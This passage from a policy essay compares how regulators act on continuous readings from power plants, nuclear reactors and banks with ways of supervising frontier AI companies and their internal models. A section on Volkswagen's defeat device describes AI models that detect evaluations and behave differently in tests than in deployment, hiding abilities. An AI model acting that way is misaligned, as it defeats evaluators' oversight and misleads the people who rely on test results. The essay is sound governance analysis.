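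The bill gives the government some advantages. The Secretary has to show only a risk, which is easier than showing that harm is likely. A court could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary, unlawful or an abuse of discretion, and judges applying that standard usually ask whether the agency reasoned sensibly, even if they would have decided differently. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional claims. The Secretary could also publish in advance a method for measuring acceleration, which would make it harder to argue that the government picked a convenient measure afterwards.

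These advantages help when a number is disputed, but they don't connect a faster pace to a particular danger. Without a test showing what the internal model can do, the sceptics are probably right that an order would fail.

A request for information or an early test needs much less evidence than a suspension. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can request additional information necessary to assess whether a company is complying. An unexplained doubling in pace seems a good reason to ask whether the company's risk framework is still adequate. If the figure turns out to be wrong, the company loses some staff time, whereas it could lose weeks of work to a mistaken suspension.

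An early full test could also give the Secretary the named model and specific danger needed for an emergency order, for instance if it showed that the internal model could carry out serious cyberattacks by itself. This is the two-stage design from rolling evaluation, with the pace of research as the quick test and a government deciding when to run the slow one.

For this to work, the authority has to set the length of the test. In a disclosure to NPR's readers about its work on Astra, SecureBio said it had agreed to five business days and received four. Under the evaluators' own standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. An authority that ordered an early test but accepted only four days would have weak evidence whatever the result.

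Lesser steps can also become a way to put off a decision. A company could answer each request slowly and incompletely while its research continued, and the authority might keep asking because it had never decided what answer would justify an order. A threshold agreed in advance would help, and it could go in the Model Report that the EU Code already requires. Each report must list the foreseeable conditions under which the company's case for accepting a model's risks would no longer hold. If a company listed a sustained doubling of its research pace, such a doubling would be grounds for an updated report and a new full assessment. The company would have to volunteer this condition, but the AI Office could ask for it before the next report is due.

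## How regulators in other fields act on continuous readings

American regulators act on routine readings from power plants, nuclear reactors and banks, under rules that set the consequences of a bad reading in advance. All three systems also use scheduled tests or inspections, partly to check that the readings are accurate.

| | Power-plant emissions | Nuclear reactors | Banks |
|---|---|---|---|
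| Measure | Tons of sulphur dioxide | Nearly 20 safety indicators | Capital as a share of assets |
| Frequency | Hourly | Quarterly | Quarterly |
| Checks | Daily to yearly tests of the monitors | Validation of the figures; inspections | Examinations by supervisors |
| Trigger | More tons than the plant has allowances for | An indicator or inspection finding worse than green | A ratio in a lower category |
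| Consequence | A fixed charge per ton and the loss of future allowances | More inspection | Restrictions, then sale or closure |
| Record | Full compliance in 2022 | Faster responses than before; effect on accidents unclear | Costly failures after 2007 and in 2023 |

### Power plants

The Acid Rain Program, which dates from 1990, caps the total sulphur dioxide that American power plants may emit. A plant must hold one allowance for each ton it emits in a year. To comply, it can cut its emissions or buy spare allowances from other plants.

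The *Plain English Guide to the Part 75 Rule* (2009), by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), explains that monitoring has to be continuous because compliance depends on total emissions. An occasional stack test, in which technicians measure the gas in a chimney, gives only the emission rate at the time of the test. Suppose a plant emits one ton an hour when its pollution controls work and ten when they don't. If the controls are broken for 400 of its 8,000 operating hours, it emits 11,600 tons, but extrapolating from a test done while they were working would give 8,000.

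EPA accepts occasional tests from some oil- and gas-fired plants that run mainly when demand is high. These plants can measure their nitrogen oxide emissions once every five years, draw a curve relating emissions to fuel use, and use it to estimate each hour's emissions from the fuel they burn.

Plants with continuous monitors must check them every day by feeding in a gas of known concentration, and the reading may be off by no more than 5% of the monitor's span (roughly its measuring range). Each quarter, staff check the monitor at low, medium and high concentrations. Once or twice a year, testers measure the chimney gas by a separate standard method and compare the results with the monitor's readings. If the difference is 7.5% or less, the plant can wait a year for the next comparison instead of about six months. EPA also checks the calibration gases and the competence of the testers.

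The rules for missing data become harsher as a monitor becomes less reliable. If a sulphur dioxide monitor has worked at least 95% of the time and the gap lasts no more than a day, the plant generally reports the average of the hours before and after. If the monitor has worked 80% to 90% of the time, the plant reports the highest value from its last 720 hours of good data. Below 80%, it generally has to report the highest concentration it could produce. If the plant skips a required check of the monitor, the data eventually become invalid and the same rules apply. A plant therefore has little to gain from switching off a monitor when emissions are high.

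A plant without enough allowances owes a penalty automatically. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) sets the penalty at $5,053 for each excess ton emitted in 2025. A plant 100 tons over its limit would owe $505,300 and would also have to give up future allowances to cover the shortfall.

EPA's *Power Sector Programs Progress Report Fact Sheet* (2024) records 100% compliance in 2022 and sulphur dioxide emissions 93% below their 1995 level. EPA's *Progress Report* says that trends in the power industry, as well as the program, contributed to the decline. Compliance is easier when a plant can buy allowances than when it has to meet a fixed limit of its own.

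The EPA's reason for continuous monitoring applies only partly to AI. If nobody measures a day of heavy emissions, those tons are permanently missing from the total. A model that gains a dangerous ability usually keeps it, so a later test can still find it, though possibly too late to prevent harm.

### Nuclear reactors

Until 2000, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rated each reactor about once every two years. A poor rating could put a reactor on a watch list but led to little beyond observation, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process*. The Dresden plant in Illinois was on the list for nearly eight of the system's last ten years.

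The Reactor Oversight Process, which replaced it, rates every reactor every three months. Owners report nearly 20 indicators covering safety, radiation protection and security (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2011). NRC's *ROP Framework* uses four colours for both the indicators and inspectors' findings, from green for very low safety significance through white and yellow to red for high significance.

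The NRC combines these results in an Action Matrix with five columns. *Reactor Performance* (2024), published by the campaign group Beyond Nuclear, explains that a reactor in the first column receives only baseline oversight. Reactors in columns 2 and 3 get more scrutiny from the NRC's regional office, and those in columns 4 and 5 get attention from its headquarters.

Nuclear plant owners compile the performance indicators themselves, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission validates them and inspects every plant, even those whose indicators are all green, the best rating. Inspectors can also find problems that no indicator measures.

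The NRC can act on a weak signal because its first response is only more inspection. If a white indicator turns out to be a false alarm, the plant loses some staff time but can keep running. The two-stage design for rolling evaluations works the same way.

The Union of Concerned Scientists argues that quarterly ratings detect decline earlier and oblige the NRC to respond. This is evidence that the NRC acts faster, but serious accidents are so rare that even two decades of ratings could hardly show whether the system prevents them.

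Many AI researchers treat the NRC as a possible blueprint, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). One lesson they draw is that regulators should monitor AI throughout development, testing and deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* is more cautious and leaves reactors out of its main comparison, because a test reactor usually poses a more local threat than a toxic chemical. But it notes that a company needs the NRC's permission before building or operating even a test reactor, so nuclear regulation also has a checkpoint before internal use.

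### Banks

American bank supervisors once had wide discretion over how to deal with troubled banks. The GAO (1991), which audits the government for Congress, studied 72 cases and concluded that supervisors should have been more forceful in 37 of them. That year Congress introduced prompt corrective action, which requires supervisors to take set steps as a bank's capital falls. Its aim, set out in *12 U.S.C. § 1831o*, is to resolve banks' problems at the lowest long-term cost to the fund that insures deposits.

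The measures are ratios of this kind:

capital ratio = capital ÷ assets

Regulators sort banks by capital into categories from "well capitalized" down to "critically undercapitalized". A bank reaches the lowest category when its tangible equity, roughly what its owners would have left after it paid its debts, falls to 2% of its assets, according to American Banker's *GAO Becomes Bank Ally in Claiming Regulators Too Focused on Capital Levels*. Regulators then have 90 days to resolve the bank, for example by selling or closing it.

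Suppose a bank has $100 billion of assets and $8 billion of equity, a ratio of 8%. If it writes off $6.2 billion of bad loans, it has $1.8 billion of equity and $93.8 billion of assets, and the ratio drops to 1.9%. But the ratio changes only when the bank records the losses, which may be long after the borrowers got into trouble.

GAO described capital as a lagging indicator in 1991, and GAO (2007) repeated the warning. The weakness seemed manageable then because, in most of the cases GAO reviewed, supervisors had responded to problems before capital fell.

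The financial crisis was a much harder test of prompt corrective action. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) counted more than 300 bank failures since 2007, at an estimated cost to the deposit insurance fund of almost $60 billion. According to American Banker, GAO found that every failed bank that had gone through prompt corrective action still cost the fund money, and that losses were similar at failed banks that had not. Bad assets and poor management had been visible well before capital fell to the triggers. *Fixing prompt corrective action* reports that the average loss rate at failed banks was higher than before the system existed.

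These comparisons suggest that a firm trigger is of limited value if most of the damage happens before it is reached. They don't prove that the triggers were useless, because the crisis was unusually severe and a study of failed banks leaves out any that recovered because supervisors restricted them in time.

In 2011, GAO suggested several changes, including adding a trigger based on something other than capital. Federal Financial Analytics, a consultancy that had long wanted such triggers, says regulators never adopted them and gives this as one reason they stood by as Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank foundered in 2023. *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (Tarullo, 2026) ranks First Republic, Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank as the second, third and fourth largest bank failures in American history by nominal assets.

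Another trigger might not have been enough, because supervisors can recognise a problem early and still fail to make a bank fix it. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024), part of its work on the 2023 bank failures, found weaknesses in how two of the regulators escalated their concerns. GAO had found much the same in 1991.

Capability tests lag much as capital ratios do, while measures of the research process are closer to the early signs of poor management. An AI regulator that acted only on test scores could be late for the same reason.

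### Volkswagen's recognisable test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed scheduled emissions tests while polluting heavily on the road. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that software detected when a car was being tested and turned on full emissions controls only then. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. EPA's 2015 notice of violation covered four-cylinder diesels from model years 2009 to 2015, so the software defeated the tests for years.

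Researchers at West Virginia University found that a 2012 Jetta and a 2013 Passat behaved differently on the road than in laboratory tests, according to Carsales' *US EPA issues Volkswagen with a warning* (2015). The EPA then told manufacturers that it would add evaluations designed to find software that causes such differences. NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015) reports that the agency would no longer rely only on laboratory tests.

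The cars failed when someone measured their emissions in ordinary use. Weekly laboratory tests would not have caught the problem, because the cars would have passed every time. A monitor in a power-plant chimney measures normal operation all year, so there is no separate emissions test to recognise.

AI researchers have used the comparison since at least *AI Deception* (2023). *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) notes that when AI has helped to defeat an evaluation, the impulse to deceive has most often come from people. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) argues that a model can develop the equivalent of a defeat device without anyone designing it. Under its definition, the system detects an evaluation, changes its behaviour without revealing this, and performs differently in the test and in deployment.

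A model that recognises a test poses the same problem, but ordinary use is a less complete check on a model than on a car. A car emits nitrogen oxides whenever it runs. Staff at an AI company use a model's research skills every day, so their work may reveal an ability the model hid in a test. They normally have no reason to ask it for help with a biological weapon, so evaluators still need to test for that ability separately.

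### Would AI measures support the same kind of action?

Emissions penalties can be automatic because a ton from one plant equals a ton from any other. *Dedicated Continuous Supervision of AI Companies* notes that nuclear regulators and banks also have widely accepted measures of risk, such as the estimated frequency of damage to a reactor's core, but there is no consensus on how to measure an AI model's safety. The Institute for Security and Technology likewise found no agreed evaluation methods for recursive self-improvement, loss of control or even cyber capability. The framework the institute reviewed would leave CAISI to develop those methods later with the companies being evaluated.

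| AI measure | Do companies measure it alike? | How could an outsider check it? | Does a set value lead to action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Largely, as a count of operations | Compare job logs with compute bills | Yes, under some laws |
| Capability test score | Only with the same tasks, tools and scoring | Rerun the test on the model | Sometimes, under company policies |
| Compute efficiency | No, because the baseline varies | Inspect training records | It did in early policies, as part of effective compute |
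| Share of work that AI leads | No | Have people rate a sample | Not at Anthropic or OpenAI |
| Pace of progress | No, because the index and period vary | Inspect internal scores and records | At Anthropic, a doubling under certain conditions |

Training compute is the AI measure most like tons of sulphur dioxide, but equal amounts of compute can produce models with very different abilities. An AI regulator could instead sort several measures into coloured bands, as nuclear regulators do, although it would have little evidence for where the bands should begin. Bank regulators had hundreds of failures from which to learn that their triggers came too late, but there are only a few frontier developers and no comparable record of AI disasters.

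Calibration is easier to copy. A company could include an old, unchanged model in its weekly tests, as a power plant uses a gas of known concentration. If the old model's average score moved by more than chance would explain, something about the test must have changed. Adding a weak and a strong model would resemble the quarterly check at three concentrations. Outside testers could also compare the quick test with a full evaluation once or twice a year. But no reference model is stronger than the best one yet built, so the company couldn't check the part of the scale that its next model might reach.

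A missing-data rule would discourage companies from skipping tests. In the earlier example, the tripwire was at 58 and scores rose by two points a week. If a company's last reading was 52, a regulator could assume a score of 54 after one missed week and 58 after three, which would set off the tripwire. A stricter rule could assume a faster rise after repeated gaps. The EPA can ask for the highest concentration a plant could produce, but nobody can calculate the highest ability a model might have, so an AI regulator would have to base its assumption on past jumps in scores.

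Regulators would have to respond to AI readings differently than to emissions readings. A charge per ton suits harm that adds up gradually and that later cuts can partly offset, but no payment can recover a stolen model. The nuclear approach fits an uncertain AI reading better.

Some authors would give supervisors more freedom than a fixed set of triggers allows. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes giving supervisors strong powers to gather information and discretion over how to respond. He accepts that they might become too deferential to the industry or use their discretion arbitrarily. *Dedicated Continuous Supervision of AI Companies* argues that the lack of agreed measures strengthens the case for flexible supervision.

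That would be affordable because there are so few companies to supervise. In 2014, the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff assigned to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. At that staffing level, supervising the three to six American companies at the frontier would take 45 to 120 people. Recruiting them could be difficult, since AI companies can pay much more than governments.

GAO's 1991 findings are a reason not to rely on supervisors' discretion alone. A rule could require supervisors to start investigating within a set number of days after a warning sign, but let them decide which records to examine and which tests to run.
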